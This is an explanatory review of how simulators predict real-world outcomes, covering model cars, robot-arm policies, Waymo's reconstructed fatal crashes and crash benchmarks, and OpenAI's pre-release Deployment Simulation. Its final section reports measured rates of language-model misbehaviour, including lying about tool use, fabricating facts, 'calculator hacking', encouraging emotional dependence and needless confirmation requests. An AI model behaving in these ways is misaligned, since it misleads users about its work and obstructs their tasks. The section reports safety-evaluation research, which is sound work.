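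The samples are small, and four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. If the modular system's real and simulated failure rates were equal, all four failures would still occur in the same setting by chance about 8% of the time. For the camera network's five false alarms, that probability is below 1%. With so few runs, the exact match between mixed reality and reality on the hard track is also partly luck. The researchers acknowledge that the car was small, the tracks were simple and the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, all of which may have made the gap larger than an industrial developer would find.

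### What driving studies usually measure

Few driving studies trace an error in the simulator through to a changed test result. The 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues selected from 4,195 publications for their survey concentrate on improving simulators. About 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, including 32% that also measure it, and the other 24% only measure it. Fifteen of the studies that try to reduce the gap don't substantively evaluate whether they succeeded.

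The survey sorts the main measurements into four families: what the sensors deliver, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three cover all four. Sensor measurements appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Eight studies report a pass-or-fail rate or a disengagement rate (how often a human had to take over).

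These counts measure what researchers publish, not how well any method works. They still matter when simulators are used as evidence, because an improvement in one family may have no effect on another. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that agreement among several simulators does not establish that they match reality, since they may share the same mistakes.

Offline scores, which come from tests on fixed recordings, may not predict how a system will drive in a closed loop. The survey cites several studies in which offline and closed-loop tests disagreed about which inputs cause failures. For example, a network that steers one degree too far left and one degree too far right on alternate frames has the same average absolute error as one that always steers one degree too far left, but only the second will tend to drift out of its lane. The camera network in the model car had a low error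 on recorded driving and completed both tracks in the first room, but it left the track on every run in the second.

### Robot arms and the choice of simulator

Robot arms are easier than cars to test both in a simulator and in reality, because a failed real-world attempt usually results in only a dropped object. Most robot arm experiments of this kind compare policies, which are learned programs that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into arm movements.

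An early and influential example is SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that Li and colleagues built in 2024 for two common robot setups. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects instead of trying to copy the real rooms exactly. They also replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping until its path matched the recording. Over about 1,500 trials, they found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. They aimed to preserve the comparison between policies, and said that simulation should not replace real trials.

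A fixed photograph does not work for a camera mounted on the robot's wrist, because the view changes as the arm moves. Zhang and colleagues solved this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can show it from any angle. They built the scenes from phone scans and corrected the colours to match the robot's own cameras. They modelled the soft objects as networks of masses and springs, and adjusted the springs until the simulated object moved like the real one in a video of someone handling it.

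They then tested four kinds of policy at several stages of training. Each policy controlled the robot in 20 attempts to pack a plush toy into a box, 27 to thread a rope through a clip and 16 to push a T-shaped block into position. The table shows the correlation r between simulated and real success rates, including results with parts of the simulator switched off and from IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator.

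| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete version | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | not run | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The simulator also reproduced some changes in performance during training. In both the simulator and reality, one policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000. A developer could therefore have used the simulator to choose which version of the policy to keep. But absolute success rates differed between the two settings for some policies, including one of the toy-packing policies, so the simulator was a less dependable guide to how often a policy would succeed.

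A high correlation between simulated and real results in one experiment may not carry over to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five newer policies and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself, and ranked the policies under each kind of change. The average rank correlation with reality was 0.70 for REALM, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER.

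SIMPLER's result in the new experiment is much weaker than its makers' findings would suggest. This may be because they designed it around different robots. The policies and tasks were also different. The correlation therefore applies to a simulator together with a particular set of policies and tasks, and developers should check it again when any of these change.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the images changed. Layout changes did the most damage in VLA-Arena, whereas unfamiliar objects did the most in reality. A team that relied on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong weakness. REALM put layout and unfamiliar objects in the right order.

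Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the simulator's appearance no longer disrupted them. Too much of this training made the policies memorize fixed movements and hid their real weaknesses. A policy adapted to the simulator is also a different system from the one tested in reality, unless the adapted version runs on the real robot too.

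Some newer simulators replace the physics engine with a learned world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after each movement. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* does this for surgical robots and uses the same kinds of comparison with a real machine. With a learned model, engineers don't have to specify every surface and spring by hand. But Zhang and colleagues warn that learned models of soft objects often sacrifice physical consistency, which matters a great deal when a task depends on contact. A convincing video of a needle passing through tissue is weak evidence if the model gets the forces wrong.

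### Which parts of the gap mattered most

Visual appearance mattered in nearly all of these experiments. It probably caused the camera network's false alarms, and in block pushing, correcting the colours made far more difference than fitting the physics. This is plausible because the systems had learned from real images, which did not prepare them for a simulator's colours. For systems that rely on a depth sensor, the equivalent problem is a simulated sensor that lacks the real one's faults.

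The importance of contact physics depended on the task. Fitting the contact physics helped most with the plush toy, whose arms and legs had to bend to go into the box, and hardly affected the rigid block. Errors in the model car's movement affected its failures less than errors in perception did. That might not hold for a full-size car braking on a wet road, where grip and weight matter much more.

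These experiments provide very little evidence about timing. The model-car study ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four kinds of test, with similar delays. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed any gap that a slower onboard computer would have caused. Of the 179 studies in the wider survey that try to reduce the gap, only two model the timing of the computing hardware.

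These experiments provide even less evidence about how other people behave. The model car's obstacles stood still, and the robot arms worked alone. The survey does include 50 driving studies that address the realism of other vehicles and 12 that address the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. But a paired experiment with people is hard to design, because a pedestrian who has seen the car stop once may step out more confidently the next time.

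### Small samples and chosen tasks

The success rates behind a correlation above 0.9 are often imprecise. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 real attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues show such intervals for each success rate and give the small number of attempts as one reason some simulated and real rates differed.

These experiments also usually test only a few systems. A simulator that ranked five policies at random would get a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. REALM's average of 0.70 across four kinds of change is better evidence than a single result, but all four rankings involve the same five policies.

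Noise in the real trials can also make an accurate simulator look inaccurate. The 2026 comparison used five real runs for each combination of policy, task and type of change. If each success rate combines all nine tasks, it is based on 45 runs, and two policies that succeed about half the time would have to differ by around 20 percentage points before the difference was clear. REALM's average rank violation was 0.03, or three percentage points, so its ranking mistakes may come from noise in the real trials. SIMPLER's violation was 0.226 when the instructions changed, which is harder to explain by chance.

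Pooling several tasks gives more data points. *H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. With 16 independent points, a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.97. But a pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the policies wrongly on every task. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 85% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 15% on a hard one, and that the simulator swaps the two scores on each task. The correlation is still 0.99, because the simulator reproduces the large difference in difficulty between the tasks. To catch such errors, *H2RBench* also calculates rank violations within each task.

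Including very weak policies also raises the correlation, r, by widening the range of scores, because a half-trained policy that always fails in reality will fail in almost any simulator too. Developers more often have to choose between two good policies, and the correlation among good policies may be much lower.

The tasks in these experiments aren't a random sample of what robots do. The 2026 comparison used tasks built or selected to match closely in simulation and reality, which is sensible for a controlled experiment but excludes whatever simulators can't represent. Zhang and colleagues left the plush toy out of their comparison with IsaacLab because IsaacLab could not simulate it stably. An average over the remaining tasks will tend to make simulators look better than they would across a whole operational domain. None of these experiments had enough real runs to measure rare failures.

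### How rare field evidence can be

In some fields, researchers seldom test systems in real settings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies that used language models to help run heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The reviewers found four papers describing pilots in real buildings, two of which covered the same programme, and none describing sustained operation. They judged no system ready for industry to adopt, three close to ready and 63 suitable only for research.

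The evidence is thinnest for systems that control equipment, where mistakes would have the most direct consequences. Of the 15 papers on controlling equipment, 12 used only simulation and one used historical data. The other two reported on the same pilot in a real office, which lasted about seven and a half weeks and recorded energy savings of 47.9% in one of its test conditions. Another paper, on cooling equipment in a hospital, describes its work as a field study, although its methods section reports tests in a simulator calibrated to the plant.

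Neubauer and colleagues attribute much of this to the resources a pilot requires. The office pilot needed a building full of sensors, months of work and occupants willing to take part, which most research groups can't arrange. Studies that generate computer models of buildings are much easier to evaluate, and they make up almost half of the review. The review included only peer-reviewed papers indexed by the end of March 2026, so a company could be running such a system in its own buildings without being counted.

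## Crash records of driverless cars set against simulated predictions

Driverless taxis have a far larger field record than language models that run buildings. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports crash data for more than 270 million miles with no human driver. Its researchers have also published simulations of how the system would handle dangerous situations. The simulations are a form of prospective assessment, which predicts safety before deployment, while the crash data allow a retrospective assessment, which measures safety from what happened in deployment. According to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, only one company had released enough data for a rigorous retrospective assessment as of December 2025.

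### Simulated deployments

Waymo estimates crash rates before release partly through "simulated deployments", a method described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In one of its two forms, test cars drive on public roads with a human ready to take over. When the human takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had kept control. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 and had 18 real collisions or other contacts, and the simulations added another 29. Including the simulated contacts raises the rate from about three to nearly eight per million miles.

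In the other form, engineers run new software on recordings of earlier drives, which lets them cover many more miles. As in any log replay, the recorded traffic can't react. The first form has a similar problem, because engineers have to assume what the other driver would have done to decide whether a simulated contact would have occurred.

Neither the crash records nor the simulated predictions provide much information about severe crashes. None of the contacts in 2019 carried a 10% or greater risk of serious injury, and human drivers would probably have had few such crashes over the same distance. Waymo's researchers therefore studied severe crashes that other people had already had.

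### Rerunning fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, replaced the human drivers in real fatal crashes with Waymo's software. They proceeded as follows:

1. They identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city near Phoenix where Waymo runs taxis. They obtained records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed.
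2. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and other records. The engineers did not know who wanted the reconstructions or why.
3. The researchers gave each party a role. The initiator made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder had to react. These roles don't assign legal fault.
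4. They kept only the roles that a Waymo car could have filled, which excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles, vehicles with trailers and roads with speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 roles, 52 as initiator and 39 as responder.
5. They put the software into one role at a time, ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

If the original driver was speeding, a simulated Waymo that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the other car through timing alone. The researchers therefore chose its starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver would take no evasive action, which is a cautious assumption because real drivers often brake or swerve.

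| Role of the simulated Waymo | Cases | Crash avoided | Crash softened | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

A softened crash still happened, but with a lower risk of serious injury. In all four, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path. In the best case, the Waymo's impact speed was 13 mph instead of the human driver's 39 mph, and the risk fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the risk fell only from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, which was waiting at a red light, just moving off or travelling at a steady speed.

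The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it looks, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small. Software that obeys signals and stays in its lane will avoid most of these crashes by design. Driverless cars may also cause crashes in ways that people don't, and such crashes wouldn't appear in a set of human crashes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating their results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

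The responder results are a harder test, but 39 cases is a small sample. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% interval for the share avoided would run from about 67% to 91%. This interval doesn't account for errors in the simulation. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, most reconstructions lacked the surrounding traffic, and the software avoided some crashes by narrow margins. The five repeated runs gave almost identical results, but they all used the same reconstruction of each crash.

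The researchers also introduced a selection effect by choosing fatal crashes, in which the original drivers had often reacted late or not at all. A different human driver in the same position might have avoided many of them too.

### Comparison with an attentive human

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues addressed the selection effect in a later study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They compared the software with NIEON, a computer model of a human driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The modelled driver is always sober and looking at the danger, which makes it more consistent than any real person.

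NIEON's reaction time depends on how quickly a danger becomes clear. For example, the danger is clear sooner when a car speeds through a red light than when one creeps into a junction. Waymo's researchers fitted the reaction times to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, based on when signs of danger first appeared and how quickly they built up. The model then brakes, or brakes and swerves, about as hard as people do in near-crashes.

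The researchers excluded the three cases in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, leaving 36 responder cases. In 20 of these, Waymo's software avoided the crash early, for example by slowing down, and never had to brake or steer hard. The comparison covers the other 16, in each of which NIEON started at the speed and position that Waymo's software had reached when the emergency began.

| Driver in the emergency | Avoided | Softened | Not softened | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
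|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 | 4 | 0 | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 of 16 | 5 | 1 | 84% |

A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance. The individual cases provide slightly stronger evidence. Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in all six cases in which NIEON crashed, mainly because it reacted sooner.

But the reactions account for little of the simulated benefit, most of which came from how the car drove before the emergency. Waymo's software avoided 32 of the 36 crashes in simulation, and Waymo's careful approach followed by NIEON's reactions avoided 30. The comparison doesn't test the driving before the emergency, because that driving is the same in both cases.

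Waymo has also used NIEON to decide whether software is ready for release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses the model to set the pass mark for a much larger collection of simulated emergencies, with a separate standard for those involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that the company applies twelve acceptance criteria before major software updates and moves into new areas. However, a pass mark doesn't give outsiders a predicted crash rate to check later.

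### The record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (without a human driver) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Waymo compares its number of crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

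| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Because the count is so small, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% once chance is taken into account. The figure for all injuries is more precise because it compares about 180 crashes with more than 1,000.

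These totals appear on Waymo's own website, and the peer-reviewed results cover fewer miles. The company's first report, *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues), covered one million miles without a reported injury. A later peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 7.14 million miles. It found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes.

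The largest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. The newer totals use the same peer-reviewed methods, but the later data have not been peer reviewed.

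Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million driverless miles that found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo took part in both studies.

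### How the human benchmark works

To build a benchmark for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and the distance people drive in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where the taxis have driven few miles. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because Waymo's own rate counts each of its cars that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, the 2022 figures were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

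The next step adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers in a city have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is three crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of five. Waymo's researchers make this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each area by the taxis' mileage there.

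Finally, they correct for injury crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 100 reported crashes imply about 147 in total. The main result holds without this correction, though the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, which probably makes them a little harder for Waymo to beat.

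Other sources of bias are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data for human drivers aren't broken down by time of day. The 32% is a national estimate, but reporting habits differ between cities. Waymo's taxis also travel empty part of the time, so fewer people are on board to be injured. This can't explain the whole reduction, because airbag crashes fell by the same 82% and an empty car's airbags still deploy.

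The benchmark also represents how people drive on average, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It can be used to test whether the taxis improve on current traffic, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person, which is the comparison NIEON was meant to provide. Waymo's researchers can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

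Researchers have tried to standardize these choices in the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. Under the checklist, studies should define crashes the same way for both groups and match the groups on location, road type and operating conditions. Its lead author, Scanlon, works at Waymo. In their paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues also recommend publishing benchmarks in advance and giving independent researchers access to the data.

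### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took a different approach to the reporting problem in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the descriptions of crashes that companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They judged that only 22% would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases.

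Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The judgements are subjective, and Teoh and colleagues still had to use Waymo's published mileage, but they made no assumption about how many crashes people fail to report.

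The two benchmarks can differ a great deal within a single city. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes raises it to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues' figure is an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo's is for the dense districts where its taxis work. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark but would be about 64% below the corrected figure of 1.9. In Phoenix, the same correction makes the two benchmarks almost equal. Waymo's benchmark is the better match if its location data are right, but the size of the reported benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

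### Crash reports are not a league table

The IIHS researchers left other companies out of their comparison of crash rates because the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Their final sample includes 488 incidents for Waymo, 141 for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 53 for Zoox. Waymo would rank worst by these counts, but that may be because it drove much further.

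Counting the reports can also overstate the number of crashes, because several companies may report the same one. The IIHS team had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date may be unrelated to safety.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of crash reports to compare companies as a problem of validity. Regulators collect the reports to monitor companies, which drive in different places under different conditions. California's disengagement reports, which count human takeovers during testing, have the same problem. A company that tests on difficult streets may have more disengagements than one that tests on easy roads, even if its software is better.

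Shares of crashes can mislead too. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48% lower than the human benchmark, yet these collisions make up about 48% of its injury crashes and only 17% of those in the benchmark. The share is high because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are much further below the benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares such shares across all the companies that file reports, and acknowledges that the method provides no information about rates.

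### Predictions and outcomes by type of crash

The breakdown by crash type is the best available way to compare Waymo's simulations with its crash record. The table combines both roles from the Chandler study and compares them with injury crashes through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's actual crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | −96% |
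| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction in both the crash records and the simulations. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for the second figure includes no difference. The simulations show the same pattern, since the software avoided both crashes in which its car was following and none of the three in which its car was in front.

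This agreement is encouraging but is a weak test of the simulator, because anyone could have predicted that a car waiting at a red light can't avoid a driver who fails to stop behind it. A harder test would be to predict something less obvious, such as how often the software fails to avoid a car turning left across its path.

The two sets of results also measure different things. The simulations used fatal crashes from one Arizona city and the software of February 2021. The road record consists mostly of minor-injury crashes in five metropolitan areas, involving many later versions of the software. Serious crashes on the road would be more comparable to the simulated ones, but there were only three, too few to divide by type. Simulation and road results agree less well on head-on crashes. The software avoided all three head-on crashes in simulation, but on the road Waymo had nine in which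 an airbag deployed, against 13 expected. That difference could be due to chance.

Waymo presents the road data as validation of its process for deciding when software is ready. That is reasonable for the process as a whole, but besides simulation the process includes test drives, hazard analysis and gradual expansion, any of which could have compensated for a poor simulator. The good crash record therefore can't show how accurate the simulations were.

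A proper check would need a numerical forecast that the company published before a launch. If Waymo had predicted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for a new city, it would expect about seven in the first ten million miles, and any number from 2 to 12 would be consistent with the forecast. After 100 million miles, it would expect 67, and the consistent range would be 51 to 83, which is proportionally narrow enough to reveal an error of more than about a quarter. Neither the Chandler study nor the NIEON comparison contains such a forecast.

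### Deaths and the 275-million-mile mark

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US death rate to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the national one. Waymo's mileage is now close to that figure. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 250 million miles, which Waymo has passed. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million.

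The public totals don't show whether any of the crashes were fatal. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and doesn't report them separately, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. That category contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports to the end of 2024. But human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Even a record with no fatal crashes over the full distance would combine many versions of the software and leave out most freeway driving, which the national death rate includes.

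### Emergency braking and earlier safety technology

Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver fails to, has been simulated and measured for longer. The Chandler study cites simulations of systems to prevent forward collisions from as early as 2011. Researchers later used insurance and crash data to measure the effect of such systems. Waymo puts the reduction in crashes where the equipped car hits the one in front at about 50%, but doesn't compare this figure with an earlier forecast.

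A comparison of crash records with simulated predictions would have to use the same measure for both. A system that reduces an impact from 30 mph to 10 mph may prevent an injury without preventing a crash, so a forecast of injuries can't be checked against a count of collisions. In the Chandler study, Scanlon and colleagues note that most earlier simulations ignored faults in the technology and had limited models of its sensors, which would tend to make the forecasts optimistic.

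Field data have tested one assumption about emergency braking. Some researchers estimated its benefits by using the number of times equipped cars were rear-ended as a stand-in for mileage, assuming that the system didn't affect how often this happened. A larger analysis with actual mileage later suggested that equipped cars were rear-ended slightly less often, so the stand-in may not be reliable.

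People's behaviour can also make a forecast wrong. The NIEON study describes research on what would happen if drivers stopped using their phones. Drivers who weren't on the phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting, so the reduction in crashes was smaller than a comparison with fully attentive driving would suggest. A simulation that only removed the phone would have overestimated the reduction.

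## Replaying real conversations to forecast how a language model will behave

Waymo's published simulations lack checkable numerical forecasts, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made such forecasts for language models. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI gives a new model messages that people sent to an older one and counts how often the new model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these counts with what happened after release.

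Developers usually test a new model on prompts they wrote or selected to be difficult. These tests can show that a model can fail in a certain way, but not how often ordinary users will see that failure. A model that gives unsafe replies to 6% of the hardest prompts might do so once in a thousand everyday messages or once in a million.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

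1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
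4. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply against fixed descriptions of the known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags for each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

This is a form of log replay. A recorded user can't react to what the model says, but that matters less here because each replay ends after one reply, before the user would have responded.

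The study covers four GPT-5-series models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All four write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

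### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later improved the simulator and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before they first looked at the real outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

A forecast's error factor is the larger of the predicted and actual rates divided by the smaller. For hateful content, the simulation predicted 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 39.0, so the error factor is 39.0/25.1, or about 1.6. A forecast of about 60 would have been equally wrong in the other direction. The table compares some of the forecasts with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

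| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor of forecast | Error factor if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
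| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, which is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change also gives a median error factor of about 1.5 over the 20 categories. The simulation was closer in 11 of them but showed no overall advantage in the registered statistical test (p = 0.66).

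The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is just under 0.9 whether one predicts the rates by simulation or by assuming they will not change.

The simulation is more useful when a rate changes a lot. It was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. However, five of the 20 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two, and none were too high by that much.

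### Comparison with difficult prompts

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in release decisions. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They cover nine categories of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

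The gap is partly due to the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so these prompts predicted no change in all three comparisons, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change substantially. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the difficult prompts 16 times (59%).

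The evidence on exact rates is also modest. The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release did better than estimates from the difficult prompts, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The April forecasts had a clearer advantage (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake that had weakened the estimates from the difficult prompts, and correcting it reduced this advantage (p = 0.047). Because they corrected it after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

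### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator differs from the live product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference between the simulated and real rates then had to come from the simulator or from chance. This is close to a paired run, since the same model answers the same messages in both settings.

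Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated replies differed from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this.

Later results support this in part. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model, repeats the exercise with GPT-5.5's conversations. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors common to both tend to cancel out.

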